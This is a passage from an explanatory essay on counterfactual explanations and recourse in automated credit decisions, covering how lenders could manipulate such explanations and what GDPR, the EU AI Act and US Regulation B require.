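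A lender can even manipulate the model itself. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) trained models for which common search methods found that two groups needed similarly large changes to get a favourable decision, so an auditor would see no unfairness. But after a small, specific adjustment to their data, people in the favoured group needed much smaller changes, up to 20 times smaller in the experiments.

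This trick relies on searches that miss the closest counterfactual. If two records are a distance δ apart, their shortest distances to approval can differ by at most δ, as long as the search is allowed to make the changes that turn either record into the other. An exact search would therefore find the nearby counterfactual even before the small change. Auditors should use an exact search where they can, or at least rerun the search on slightly altered records.

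Showing several options reduces the lender's power to steer applicants but doesn't remove it. A lender that shows three of ten valid options still hides seven, and it can choose among 120 different sets of three. If it must include the closest option for each feature the applicant can change, it can no longer omit the raise in order to promote its own product. But it can still influence the result by choosing the distance measure, the permitted changes and the order of the options.

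Offering more options won't reveal an objectionable reason that the action set excludes. If the action set holds age fixed, no option will mention age, so the bank has to give the main reasons separately.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh similarly recommend that every decision come with an explanation of its main reasons, with practical advice presented separately as a recommendation. They also suggest that designers record their assumptions and methods in advance so that auditors can check them. This would stop a bank from changing its rules case by case, but it wouldn't make those rules neutral. Even identifying the main reason requires choosing a method, because the feature with the largest weight can differ from the one that gives the closest single change.

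They are also wary of interfaces that let people browse counterfactuals, including the one Bove and colleagues tested, because people may settle on whichever explanation they like. This is a fair objection to using such tools to explain a decision, but it is much weaker when an applicant already knows the main reasons and wants a plan they can carry out.

### What the law requires

None of the three legal sources below requires a lender to offer recourse or several options. They require explanations or reasons, which an applicant may not be able to act on.

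Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile-phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result, and that a complex formula would not be enough.

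The Court added that a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person to what extent different data would have changed the result. This supports the use of counterfactuals, but only as one possible form of explanation. The judgment doesn't require the different data to be attainable, and it sets no number of examples. The judgment also requires a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret to submit it to the data protection authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

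Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those used for credit scoring of individuals. If a decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for an explanation. The organisation must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Günther and colleagues argue that explanation cards could help providers meet some of the Act's requirements, but Article 86 does not require a particular format.

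Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the main rules on high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it depends on the definition of a high-risk system, which is among the rules the Commission proposed to delay, so lenders should check the current text of Articles 6 and 113 before deciding how the right applies to them.

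**US Regulation B**, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. A statement that they failed to reach the required score is not enough. According to the official commentary, no fixed number of reasons is required, but more than four are unlikely to be helpful. This guidance applies to reasons and doesn't limit how many recourse options a lender can offer. The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of employment" can be a sufficient reason.

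The commentary restricts the kind of hiding that Sullivan and Kasirzadeh describe, because a lender may not leave out a principal reason for a refusal, even if that reason is age. Regulation B also prohibits credit-scoring systems from counting age against applicants who are 62 or over, so the 65-year-old could have grounds to challenge the refusal.

Reasons that satisfy the law can still be poor advice for the applicant. One method the commentary accepts for choosing the reasons is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who scored at or slightly above the threshold. Suppose those people earn $40,000, owe $6,000 and have been in their jobs for three years on average. Our applicant is 0.8 points behind them on income, 0.6 points behind on time in the job, and level with them on card debt. The bank's notice would list income and time in the job but not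 card debt, although the applicant on the public pay scale needs to repay some of it to qualify within a year. To help this applicant, a US lender has to add the repayment plan to the notice and keep the reasons the law requires.
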